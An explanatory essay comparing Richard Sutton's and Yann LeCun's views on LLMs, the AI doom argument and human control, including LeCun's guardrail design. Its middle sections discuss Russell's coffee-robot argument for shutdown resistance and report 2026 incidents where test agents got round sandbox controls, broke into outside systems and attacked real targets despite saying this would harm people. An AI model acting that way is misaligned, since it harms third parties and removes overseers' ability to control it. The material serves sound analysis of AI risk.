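# Richard Sutton and Yann LeCun on AI doom and human control of AI

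## Who Sutton and LeCun are, and why both doubt large language models

Richard Sutton and Yann LeCun are computer scientists whose work underlies much of modern artificial intelligence. Both have won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. Both reject the doom argument, which holds that superintelligent AI, meaning AI that outperforms people across nearly all intellectual tasks, would probably escape human control and kill or permanently disempower humanity. They disagree about human control. LeCun wants machines that plan towards goals, and within guardrails, set by people, while Sutton expects AI to succeed humanity as the leading power and thinks people should welcome successors with goals of their own. Both also think the AI industry has bet on the wrong technology, and this view influences much of what they say about risk.

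That technology is the large language model (LLM), a neural network that engineers first train to predict the next token, a word or part of one, in a text. They usually then train it further on human ratings or checkable tasks. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on LLMs. Sutton's alternative comes out of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. LeCun's centres on the world model, the part of a system that predicts what state of the world will follow from an action.

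### Two careers and two companies

Sutton, a professor at the University of Alberta, helped found reinforcement learning. He devised temporal-difference learning, in which a system continually predicts the outcome and learns from each change in its prediction, without waiting for the final result. In chess, taking a piece raises the predicted chance of winning, and the rise immediately reinforces the move. He wrote the field's standard textbook with Andrew Barto, who had supervised his doctorate, and the two shared the 2024 Turing Award, as 钟 (2026) recounts in *年近70，强化学习之父Sutton创业成立Oak Lab，向LLM范式宣战*. In July 2026 he left Keen Technologies, John Carmack's startup, and founded Oak Lab with a former student, Khurram Javed. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, quotes him calling current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient". Oak Lab aims to build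 an agent with a trillion parameters that learns continuously on 20 watts, roughly the power a brain uses. Javed concedes that this is impossible with today's memory chips and expects it to take five to ten years.

LeCun became known for his work on convolutional neural networks, which are used in much of computer vision. He shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He is a professor at New York University and was for years chief AI scientist at Meta. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he left Meta to build world models at his startup, AMI Labs. He is now the startup's executive chairman. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), the company has raised more than $1 billion. In the Brown lecture, he called the industry's expectation that LLMs will reach human-level intelligence "complete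 BS".

Each company is pursuing its founder's own alternative to LLMs, so both men now have a financial interest in LLMs proving limited. But both were arguing that LLMs are limited before they had companies to promote.

### Sutton: imitation without a goal

In 2019 Sutton published "The Bitter Lesson", an essay arguing that methods which scale with computation have repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge. People who scale up LLMs revere the essay, so it caused some surprise when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that LLMs were the wrong place to start. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had been criticising LLMs since 2019, wrote in *Game over for pure LLMs* that Sutton now sounded exactly like him.

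In the interview, which Patel published as *Richard Sutton*, Sutton's argument begins with the training data. An LLM learns from examples of the form "here is a situation, and here is what a person did", so it learns to predict what a person would say. In his view, it can imitate people who have a model of the world without having one itself. Patel objected that nothing could predict trillions of tokens of internet text without building such a model, and that an LLM can give a sensible answer when asked what a user is likely to say next. Sutton agreed that the answer would be sensible but denied that it was a prediction in any substantive sense, because the LLM will not change if the user says something different. Patel brought up models that abandon a bad approach halfway through a maths problem. Sutton replied that the next token is the model's own action, not a prediction of what the world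 will do in response.

Patel and Sutton were talking about different things. Patel's examples show an LLM using information about consequences within a single conversation, while Sutton wants a failed prediction to change the model permanently. Both can be right, and if they are, much of the complaint that LLMs lack world models is really a complaint that their learning stops.

Sutton also argues that large language models lack goals. He uses John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. He does not count predicting tokens as a goal, because the predictor has no influence on which tokens arrive. Without a goal, he argues, there is no right thing to say, and so no ground truth to correct a belief against. He therefore rejects Patel's suggestion that imitation supplies a good "prior", a starting point for later experience to refine, because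 a prior has to be about something.

Patel then asked about reinforcement learning on top of an LLM, suggesting that a model that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad must have had the goal of getting the problems right. Sutton partly agreed. "The math problems are different," he said, since a prover can have the goal of finding a proof. But in the physical world, he argued, a learner has to discover the consequences of actions for itself.

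This concession covers a lot more in 2026 than it seems to. Developers now routinely follow text prediction with reinforcement learning, which is trial and error for reward: the model attempts a task, a checker or a human rater scores the attempt, and training adjusts the network to make high-scoring attempts more likely. So "no goal" describes the first stage of an LLM's training quite well, but it describes the finished product rather badly.

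Sutton's third complaint holds up better. "Their weights never change," he said of LLM assistants in August 2026, in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. Weights are the adjustable numbers that store what a network has learned, and developers normally freeze them before release. Sutton thinks this cannot work, because of what he and Javed call the big world hypothesis. The world contains many other agents as complicated as the learner, so no learner can hold an accurate model of all of it. Each has to use approximations and keep adjusting them to the part of the world it is in. He also calls training on synthetic data "a big mistake", because the program that generates the data is a very small world.

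Sonya Huang, one of the hosts, pointed out that assistants remember users and learn from the text they are given. Javed replied that extra text changes the network's temporary state but not its knowledge. The hosts had a better counterexample in Cursor, a coding tool whose autocomplete model receives new weights based on what users do. Javed agreed that this was continual learning, but said it was inefficient. Cursor pools data from thousands of people, so nobody can teach a private copy anything specific. It pools the data because a network that updates on one example at a time tends to lose what it already knew, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Sutton believes the right algorithm will solve this problem. He proposes learning a separate step size for every weight and using a method called continual backprop, which keeps introducing new random units into the network.

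Patel asked several times why researchers shouldn't start with an LLM and add all this afterwards. Sutton replied that nothing forbids it in principle, but that historically, researchers who start from human knowledge have grown attached to it and been overtaken by people with more scalable methods. His favourite case is AlphaZero, which surpassed the Go program AlphaGo by dropping human games and learning from self-play alone. The pattern is real, but Go has perfectly specified rules and a program can easily practise by playing itself. Sutton himself told Patel that the bitter lesson need not hold for the next 70 years. Javed, who was milder, has no objection to any amount of pre-training as long as learning continues after release, although he doubts that the new algorithms would work on an existing model.

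Sutton told Sequoia's hosts that LLMs were an "amazing scientific breakthrough" in the use of language, but that language is "like 20 percent or a quarter of intelligence". He did not explain how he reached that figure, and it is best read as meaning that most of the work remains.

### LeCun: the wrong things to predict

LeCun approaches the problem through perception. For years he tried to get neural networks to understand the world by predicting what happens next in a video, and he was surprised when the same method worked for text first. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google in the journal *Daedalus*, he attributes this to text being unusually easy to predict. A vocabulary is finite, so a network can assign a probability to every possible next word. Nobody knows how to do that for every possible next video frame. Most of the detail in a frame is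 also unpredictable, so trying to predict all of it is wasted effort.

LeCun wants the network to discard that detail and predict what is left, as physics does. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates pressure to temperature without using the position and speed of every molecule. His design for doing this is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder turns the input into an abstract representation, and a predictor predicts the representation of what comes next. The two are trained together to reduce the difference between the predicted representation and the actual one, so the network never has to predict pixels. Training has to prevent "collapse", where the encoder produces the same output for every input and prediction becomes trivially perfect.

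Besides a good representation, LeCun wants a world model, which predicts the state of the world at time t + 1 from its state at time t and an imagined action. A system can plan by chaining these predictions together and searching for a sequence of actions that leads to a target state. LeCun thinks all intelligent problem-solving is search of this kind, and that a pure LLM does none, because it produces one token after another with no procedure for improving the whole. He acknowledges that some systems generate many candidate answers and have a second network pick the best, but he calls this a very primitive form of search. He thinks systems should search through abstract representations instead of strings of words.

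LeCun also argues from the quantity of data, as 杨 (2026) reported in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*. The public internet holds 20 to 30 trillion tokens at about three bytes each, or roughly 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has taken in about as much through the optic nerve, which carries about two megabytes a second, over about 16,000 waking hours. He concludes that text alone will never produce human-level AI. The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because bytes are a poor measure of what a learner can extract. One moment of vision largely repeats the last, and people blind from birth grow up intelligent without any visual data.

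LeCun used to have a more sweeping argument. LeCun (2023), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a set of slides for a talk at MIT, let e stand for the probability that any one token takes an answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

With e = 0.01 and n = 100, this gives 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 1,000 tokens it falls to about one in 23,000. LeCun concluded in his slides that LLMs of this type were "doomed" without a major redesign.

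Multiplying the probabilities assumes that errors occur independently at each token and are never corrected. Neither assumption appears in the slides, and current systems violate both. A model that writes out its working can return to a correct answer if it detects a mistake and starts again. A reliable checker changes the calculation even more. If one attempt succeeds 37% of the time, ten independent attempts include at least one success about 99% of the time, and the checker can identify it. The formula is still a useful warning about long output that nobody checks, but it has become unconvincing as a proof that LLMs cannot improve. It is not used in the *Daedalus* conversation.

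### Where the remedies differ

Sutton and LeCun describe similar machines. Sutton told Patel that an agent needs four parts: a policy that chooses actions, a value function that estimates how well things are going, a perception component, and a "transition model" that predicts what an action will lead to. The transition model fits LeCun's definition of a world model. Both men also use a journey as an example. Sutton's is Patel's trip from California to Edmonton, and LeCun's slides show a plan for getting from New York to Paris that starts with going down to the street for a taxi.

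Sutton and LeCun disagree about what drives learning. For Sutton it is reward, which the agent pursues by trial and error throughout its life, though he adds that the transition model learns from everything the agent senses. LeCun relies on self-supervised learning, in which a network trains itself by predicting parts of its data from other parts, without reward or human labels. The system then chooses actions by planning against cost functions that designers specify. In his 2023 slides, LeCun advises researchers to "Abandon Reinforcement Learning" except to make repairs when a plan goes wrong, because he says it needs "insane amounts of trials". The choice also affects control, since designers can write LeCun's cost functions in advance, whereas Sutton's agent would set many of its own sub-goals.

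At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference on 19 July 2026, Sutton said that the industry was wrongly building world models as low-level physics simulators, which he called an extremely narrow reading of the term (胡, 2026, *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*). He said a proper model should be able to answer questions like "if I take this job, will I be happy?" His own design, OaK (for "options and knowledge"), has the agent invent its own sub-problems and learn skills for solving them, so that it can plan in large steps.

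This criticism does not appear to be aimed at LeCun, whom 胡's report does not mention. 金 (2026) reports in *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿* that on the same day Sutton listed LeCun's company among the new firms devoted to learning from experience, and took this as a sign that the field was coming round to that approach. The criticism would also fit LeCun poorly, because he has argued for years against predicting pixels and wants a hierarchy of models whose upper levels drop detail in order to predict further ahead.

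Neither programme has yet produced anything that competes with LLMs across the full range of tasks. The main recent development is a study that LeCun and Randall Balestriero posted on 29 October 2026. According to Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM ne…*, they say it shows a small model, well supplied with data, forming a better picture of the world than an LLM 660 times its size. That would support LeCun's view of representations, but it leaves open whether a machine can plan with them.

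### The evidence of late 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. He had found it with Claude, a large language model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several separate proof-checkers.

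Five months earlier, in a speech in June 2026, Sutton had said that generative AI trained by supervised learning, or learning to reproduce examples of the right answer, cannot make novel discoveries. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a very novel discovery, so it appears to contradict him. Sutton could reply that developers also train current models by reinforcement learning, but then his statement would not apply to any leading model.

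Another possible escape is to credit the human. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, argues that the result needed months of expert guidance and that current AI could not have managed it alone. Alpöge's own account, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, bears out part of this. He chose the approach and steered the work to the right setting. Then, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", and he credits it with dozens of ideas that left him in awe. So some of the discovering was Claude's. It was not a lone event, either: on 6 October OpenAI had announced 722 manuscripts, each solving a well-known open problem, as Häggström (2026) recalls in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*

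Under LeCun's old formula, even at one token per line, the prover would need an error rate of about one in 25 million just to have an even chance of writing the proof's 17 million lines without a mistake. This doesn't matter because Lean rejects faulty steps and the prover can try again.

Both men had made an exception for mathematics before November. Sutton made his in the Patel interview and repeated it to Sequoia's hosts in August. He said that in mathematics, as in Go, the system already has the model, because Lean determines which state of the proof follows from each step. LeCun said in Seoul in October that LLMs do well at coding and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). So neither man invented the exception afterwards as an excuse, but LeCun's is a retreat from his 2023 slides, which listed "Reasoning, planning, math" among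 the things LLMs are not good for.

Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, said the proof showed that superintelligence was arriving. LeCun joked in reply that an AI that still can't drive is "une drôle de superintelligence", a funny sort of superintelligence, as Imperatrice (2026) reports in *« La superintelligence est en train d'arriver »*. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, so his objection holds only if driving means driving anywhere, in any conditions, which a teenager can learn in hours. In that sense he has a point, and a mathematical proof doesn't answer it. Sutton seems to have made no widely reported comment on the proof.

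Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading proponent of the doom argument, drew a broader conclusion from the Riemann proof. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he argued that the same methods should make AI very good at anything one can definitely test, including "make AI better at making AI". The weakness in this argument is that tests differ greatly in cost and reliability. A new training method can be tested by running it and measuring the improvement, but each run costs money, takes time and gives a noisy result, whereas Lean can check a proof definitively at almost no cost. A model therefore gets far fewer tries at improving AI than at proving theorems, and needs better judgement about which ones to make. That puts AI research somewhere between mathematics, where Sutton and LeCun both make an exception to their doubts about LLMs, and the physical world, where both think LLMs fall short.

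Even if LLMs stalled there, that would not refute the doom argument, because neither man thinks superintelligence requires LLMs. LeCun told Manyika there was "no question in my mind" that machines will one day match people in every domain, though at Brown he said that within five years researchers might at best be convinced they were on a good path. Sutton, who like LeCun is trying to build general intelligence, told his July audience that it might take five, ten or twenty years.

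## Which steps of the doom argument each man rejects

People put the doom argument in different ways, but nearly every version depends on four premises:

1. People will build superintelligent AI.
2. It will tend to seek power.
3. People will not be able to control it.
4. The result will be a catastrophe for humanity.

Sutton and LeCun both expect superintelligence. LeCun denies both that it will seek power and that people would be unable to control it. Sutton thinks power will pass to the most intelligent agents but denies that this would be a catastrophe. Their reasons largely conflict, because if LeCun is right, people will stay in charge and the succession that Sutton welcomes (his word for the passing of leading power to AI or AI-augmented people) won't happen.

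Sutton does not think superintelligence is far off, either. In March 2025 he put the chance that someone would create human-like intelligence at one in four by 2030 and one in two by 2040, according to BetaKit's *New Turing Award winner Richard Sutton calls doomers "out of line"* (2025). Those odds would alarm anyone who found the other three premises likely.

The premise about power usually rests on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would all find it useful to gain power and avoid being switched off. Suppose a company tells a very capable AI to make as much money as possible on the stock market. A shutdown would end the earnings and more power would increase them, so the AI has a reason to resist shutdown and seek power, even though nobody gave it either goal. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, still argues this way.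 Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, quotes his warning that AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people".

### LeCun's reasons for expecting no takeover

LeCun gave his best-known reason in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American article he wrote with the neuroscientist Tony Zador. They argue that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in primate evolution. AI never went through the natural selection that gave animals a survival instinct, so its intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. Even among animals, high intelligence can exist without a drive to dominate, as it does in female orangutans.

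This is a good argument against the killer robots in movies, which want power for its own sake. It doesn't address the stock-market case, where the AI seeks power only because power helps with the task.

LeCun gave two more reasons in Seoul on 12 October 2026, according to *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"* (박지은, 2026). He called an AI takeover science fiction, saying that AI advances gradually and in many separate fields, so no super-powered system can suddenly appear and rule humanity. He also said that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft.

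These two claims depend on each other. Engineers made jets safe partly by learning from disasters, and LeCun has pointed out that early jetliners lost their wings. That method works when each failure is small enough to survive and study. It doesn't work if people could not recover from the first serious failure of a superintelligence, so LeCun needs gradual progress to guarantee that smaller failures come first. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, argued in 2019 that as agents become more powerful, they find it easier to exploit badly chosen goals and each mistake does more harm, which leaves less time to react. So even gradual progress can leave people too little time to correct mistakes.

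LeCun also told his audience in Seoul that today's AI is not smart enough to control humanity, and that outside mathematics and software it only reproduces what people already know. But few proponents of the doom argument think today's systems could take over. His exception for software is also awkward, because AI is itself software, and so are the systems that AI agents broke into in July 2026.

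### Russell's coffee robot

The main objection to LeCun comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook. The two argued on Facebook in 2019, in a thread preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Russell described a toy Markov decision process, a mathematical model of an agent choosing actions to maximise its expected reward. In Russell's example, a robot receives reward only for fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off first, but the robot has a button that disables the human.

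Let the coffee be worth 1, and let p be the probability that the human switches the robot off before it returns. The robot's expected reward is then

leave the human alone: 1 − p
press the button: 1

Pressing is better whenever p is above zero. Russell stressed that the wish to fetch the coffee is enough to produce this result, without hatred or a survival instinct.

LeCun replied that he understood the point, but that it mattered only in a "fantasy world" whose engineers were clever enough to build superintelligence and stupid enough to give it objectives without safeguards. He compared it to warning that cars without brakes will kill people. In Russell's model, a safeguard is a penalty, h, for harming a person. With this penalty, pressing the button is worth 1 − h, and the robot leaves the human alone as long as h is greater than p. Russell's conclusion therefore holds for the objective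 he wrote down, but adding this one term changes it, as LeCun argued.

But one penalty term is not enough. Defending LeCun, Zador suggested that an all-powerful robot needn't kill anybody, since it could put an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch. The forcefield would harm no one, so the robot would avoid the penalty and earn the full reward of 1. Russell answered that researchers are also trying to prevent robots that nobody can switch off. Designers would then need another term for tampering with the switch, and more for any other workarounds the robot might find. Another participant, Richard Mallah, said there were too many such caveats to write them all in.

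LeCun also argued that the robot loses its reason to survive once it has delivered the coffee, which is true of an errand but not of an open-ended job like making money. If the robot misbehaves, he said, its handlers can add new terms to its objective. People normally correct machines this way, but it assumes the robot will let them, and by Russell's reasoning a machine that maximises its present objective has a reason to stop anyone changing it. LeCun added that any machine is vulnerable to physical attack, and that a second AI built solely to neutralise a rogue one would win, given similar computing power, because specialised machines always beat general ones. That rule looks less dependable now that a general-purpose language model has helped prove the Riemann hypothesis.

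In the exchange, LeCun offered Facebook, where he then worked, as an example of successful correction. He said the company had stopped maximising clicks, and later time spent in the app, when it saw the side effects. Russell replied that this proved his own point, because competent people had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions. Both readings are fair, because Facebook did correct its mistake, but only after the system had been running at full scale.

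By the end of the debate, LeCun had agreed that nobody can foresee all the consequences of a fixed objective and that designers must therefore be able to update it. He still doubted that anyone would accidentally build a machine that was badly designed, impossible to modify and powerful enough to threaten humanity. Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador would accept a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk. Alex Turner, in *review of debate on instrumental convergence*, later complained that both sides had missed the real issue, which is how likely it is that seeking power is the best strategy, or that training produces power-seeking. That seems right, because Russell proved only that it can happen and LeCun showed only that it need not, without either estimating the probability.

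### The incidents of July 2026

In 2019 LeCun also argued that essentially no AI system was autonomous, and that a trained system could not spontaneously depart from its original behaviour. This is no longer true. ABC7 New York's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) says that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, and that Meta reported a similar case in August.

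LeCun has "zero concerns" about these incidents, Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he told her. He blamed the "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments in which companies test AI, and said such incidents were "totally preventable".

Four cases at Anthropic fit his explanation well. An outside partner had built the tests, and the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them online. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as severe.

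The break-in at Hugging Face, an AI startup, fits about half of LeCun's account. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability in a sandbox when they got round the controls that isolated them from the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems. LeCun is right about the oversight. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that weeks earlier the company had missed or ignored several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. OpenAI had also turned off certain safeguards for the tests.

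But nobody had asked the models to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI calls their actions unintended, "a byproduct of the models attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations". They pursued the goal they were given but disregarded a limit that came with it, as Russell's robot does. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) therefore discusses misalignment (a model's failure to act as its developers intend) as well as gaps in the safeguards.

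LeCun's account is the worst fit for an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. On 28 July its staff discovered that agents in a cybersecurity test had acted against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a software project unrelated to the test. AISI (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, so this sandbox had not leaked.

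The model also seems to have mattered. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 10 runs with unsanctioned actions out of 122, across several models. Nine of the ten were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which leaves one in the other 79. Poor test design cannot explain such a difference between models that faced the same challenge.

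To find out why the model had done it, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the test in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The problem was most prominent in Mythos 5, but the researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

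LeCun could answer that better containment would have prevented all of this. AISI agrees that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves, and it no longer gives agents internet access by default. Containment solves the problem for tests, but it helps less with the agents that companies sell, because those agents are meant to act on real systems, often for hours without supervision.

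None of these incidents comes close to a takeover. They show agents using harmful means towards a harmless goal, which is a mild form of what instrumental convergence predicts, and they show people regaining control afterwards. They are stronger evidence against LeCun's reply to Russell. In 2019 he asked why anyone would be so stupid as to leave out the brakes. In 2026 he explained the incidents by saying that leading AI companies built terrible sandboxes and don't understand cybersecurity. If so, the people building the most capable systems do leave out the brakes, and "totally preventable" is not very reassuring. LeCun needs a reason to expect more competence from them as the stakes rise. In aviation, regulators enforced competence. His own answer in Seoul was safety standards, which somebody would have to write and enforce.

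### The calls for a slowdown

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged the AI industry to slow down. He warned that within six months to a year a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet unless companies spent more time on safeguards. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that development "should be slower than it otherwise could be", as ABC7 New York reports.

LeCun rejected the idea in Seoul, arguing that AI is too limited to be a threat and that progress is gradual. He also said developers can fine-tune an LLM (train it further) so that it does not give dangerous answers. That may be true of answers, but the July incidents involved actions, and Mythos 5 could give the right answer about harming people and attack anyway.

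LeCun's comparison with aircraft could even support a modest slowdown, since safety standards take time to write and test, and Amodei was asking for time for safeguards. To reject a slowdown, LeCun has to believe either that standards can keep up with the present pace of development or that current systems are too weak to need them yet. He seems to believe the latter.

Sutton does not appear to have commented publicly on these calls. His closest remarks came in a speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference on 17 July 2026, about two months before them. He said some people have reasons to exaggerate AI's importance, and especially its speed (Dale, 2026, *图灵奖得主重磅发言*). He called current AI weak and unreliable, though very useful. Someone who believes that will see little urgency in slowing down, but Sutton did not address the policy question.

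### Sutton: power will pass, and that is no catastrophe

Sutton is just as dismissive of the fear as LeCun. "The doomers are out of line and the concerns are overblown," he told BetaKit in March 2025, shortly after winning the Turing Award. He most feared that AI would become a scapegoat for the world's problems, and he was disappointed that fellow researchers were helping to demonise their own field. He does see some dangers. He said he would not work on military AI and that people should be wary of believing chatbots, though he blamed the chatbot problem on human gullibility.

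Six months later, in Shanghai, Sutton said that fear of AI was "exaggerated and stoked by certain organizations and people that benefit from it". But he accepted several steps of the doom argument in the same speech. According to *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), a report on the city government's website, he predicted that researchers will create true intelligence, that it will surpass present human intelligence, and that power will naturally flow to the most intelligent agents. He said people should embrace this "with courage, pride and a sense of adventure".

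Sutton predicts that power will flow to the most intelligent agents. If he is right, it hardly matters whether they seek it, so his prediction can replace both of the premises that LeCun denies without any theory of what machines want. The coffee robot and the July incidents are therefore not objections to his view.

Sutton's reason for calling the concerns "overblown" is less clear. The word suits an event that is unlikely or a long way off, but he himself forecasts that humanity will lose its leading position. He could consistently mean that AI is arriving more slowly than people fear, since he has complained that its speed is exaggerated. He could also mean that people will lose their supremacy but not their lives or their welfare. He told the Shanghai audience that AI and people could both flourish through decentralised cooperation, but that possibility doesn't show that the violent outcomes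 are improbable. The doom argument covers permanent disempowerment as well as death, and he disagrees with the doomers about disempowerment mostly because his values differ from theirs.

### Remarks about motives

Both men also attribute their opponents' fears to those opponents' interests or state of mind. LeCun told Forlini that many people in AI safety have "an agenda to push", by which he meant effective altruism, a philosophical movement much concerned with the risks of AI. He called the movement "super toxic" and Amodei "completely deluded". Capacity's *'Don't listen to CEOs'* (2026) reports that in May 2026, when discussing forecasts of job losses, he had advised people not to listen to AI chief executives, because they have "a vested interest" in making their products seem powerful.

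The commercial explanation works better for predictions of job losses than for predictions of extinction. A boss who predicts that AI will replace office workers is advertising what it can do. But LeCun told Forlini that saying AI could kill everyone is "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine", so it would be a strange thing to say for profit. That leaves him with delusion as the explanation, for which he offers little evidence beyond Amodei's connections with effective altruists.

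Interests matter when people have to take someone's word for a claim. An outsider can't easily check Amodei's forecast about swarms of agents, so it is reasonable to ask what he gains by making it. The same goes for LeCun and Sutton when they call LLMs weak, since each has founded a company to build an alternative. But anyone can check the reasoning in Russell's coffee robot argument, and its conclusion would be the same even if he were selling something.

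## LeCun's case for AI that stays under human control

LeCun expects people to keep control of machines that are smarter than they are. He uses "control" to mean that people set a machine's goals and its designers build in limits it cannot act outside. He doesn't mean that people will follow or check every step of its work.

In his *Daedalus* conversation with Manyika, LeCun compares future AI systems to a staff of diligent research assistants. They may be better than the scientist in charge at solving any given problem, but "we will still be their boss", because people will decide what they work on. Professors already direct doctoral students who are smarter than they are, by pointing to an area worth exploring and waiting for the student to come back with something interesting. LeCun acknowledges that a doctoral student, unlike these systems, should eventually become independent.

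The comparison shows that someone can direct work without being the best at it, but it doesn't explain why the staff obey. Human assistants want their salaries, fear the law and mostly have consciences. A machine has none of these unless somebody builds in an equivalent. LeCun also told Manyika that scientists only make breakthroughs on "a very long leash". If the same is true of machines, the boss will see little of what they do, and most of the control will have to come from the built-in limits.

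### Limits by design instead of fine-tuning

Developers make an LLM behave well largely by fine-tuning it on answers that experts have written or people have rated. LeCun objects that there are infinitely many possible questions, so developers can't cover them all. On the questions they miss, a system that had seemed brilliant can suddenly produce nonsense. The same problem affects safety, because fine-tuning changes what an LLM tends to do without adding a step that checks each answer against a rule. Developers often add separate filters to do this, which already moves toward LeCun's approach.

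In slides for a 2024 lecture at Harvard, LeCun calls for systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". He proposes objective-driven AI, in which a system chooses its actions by minimising objective functions that its designers specify. In his 2023 slides, he applies the idea to a chatbot. The system first plans its answer by searching for an abstract representation that scores well on the task and on guardrails for things like factuality and toxicity. An LLM then turns the plan into words. LeCun writes in the 2023 slides that minimising the objective functions "gives guarantees" and makes fine-tuning on human ratings unnecessary.

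That claim is too strong. Nobody has a formula for toxicity, so developers would have to train the guardrail on examples, and it would also miss some of the long tail of unusual cases those examples don't cover. The LLM also writes the text after the guardrail has checked the plan, so it can still express a harmless plan badly. The more modest benefit is that developers can test and improve the guardrail separately from the rest of the system.

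### How objective-driven AI works

The fullest description is in a position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022). To take a deliberate action, the system goes through a loop:

1. A perception module turns data from the sensors into a representation of the current state of the world.
2. An actor module proposes a sequence of actions.
3. The world model predicts the states that would follow.
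4. A cost module scores the predicted states. In the later slides, a task cost measures the distance from the goal, and guardrail costs apply to every state along the way.
5. The actor revises the plan to lower the total cost, and the system repeats the prediction and scoring until it settles on a cheap plan.
6. The system carries out the first action or first few, observes the result and starts again.

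Engineers call this model-predictive control and have long used it to run machinery. In LeCun's version, the system learns its world model and part of its cost function from data.

Designers hard-wire the intrinsic cost, which is the part of LeCun's proposed system that is not learned. It gives an immediate score to things like damage, an empty battery or dangerous heat. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* also lists violations of hard-coded behavioural constraints. LeCun says that neither learning nor outside interference may change the intrinsic cost, because otherwise the system could drift towards bad behaviour.

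The learned part is the critic, which predicts future intrinsic cost. It trains on the system's memory by comparing its prediction for a past state with the intrinsic cost that followed. For example, a robot walking away from its charger has a full battery now, but its critic can learn that such walks tend to lead to high intrinsic cost later.

Another module, the configurator, prepares all the others for each task. It chooses subgoals and sets the weight of each term in the cost, including the intrinsic terms. This leaves a gap in the 2022 design, because a guardrail that nobody can alter has no effect if the configurator sets its weight to zero. The later slides call guardrails "immutable", but designers would also have to fix the weights to make that true.

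A larger weakness is that the system can act without checking its guardrails. Planning is slow, and the system can plan for only one task at a time, so LeCun lets it turn practised skills into reflexes, much as people do when they learn to drive. A separate network trains on the actions that planning has chosen, then acts directly on what the system perceives, without using the world model or the cost functions. A reflex tends to respect the guardrails because it learned from examples that did, but it isn't guaranteed to. LeCun makes the same complaint about fine-tuned LLMs. Designers could check each reflex against the guardrails before it takes effect, but the system would lose some of the speed that reflexes are meant to provide.

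### A robot with a choice of routes

The 2022 paper supplies the weights and the slides supply the guardrails. Together they give this rule: choose the actions that minimise

C(s[1], …, s[T]) + Σᵢ wᵢ × (Gᵢ(s[1]) + … + Gᵢ(s[T]))

Here s[1] to s[T] are the predicted states, C is the task cost, each Gᵢ is a guardrail cost, and wᵢ is its weight.

As an illustration, with invented numbers, suppose a robot has to cross a room. One route takes 4 seconds but passes close to a person, which has a guardrail cost of 1. Another takes 7 seconds and keeps clear. The task cost is the time in seconds, and the guardrail has a weight of 10:

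close route: 4 + 10 × 1 = 14
clear route: 7 + 10 × 0 = 7

The robot takes the clear route. If somebody moves a sofa and that route now takes 15 seconds, the robot takes the close route instead, because its total is still 14 (4 seconds plus a penalty of 10). The robot is working as designed. With a weight of 10, it accepts a delay of up to ten seconds to avoid passing close to someone, and this detour would add eleven.

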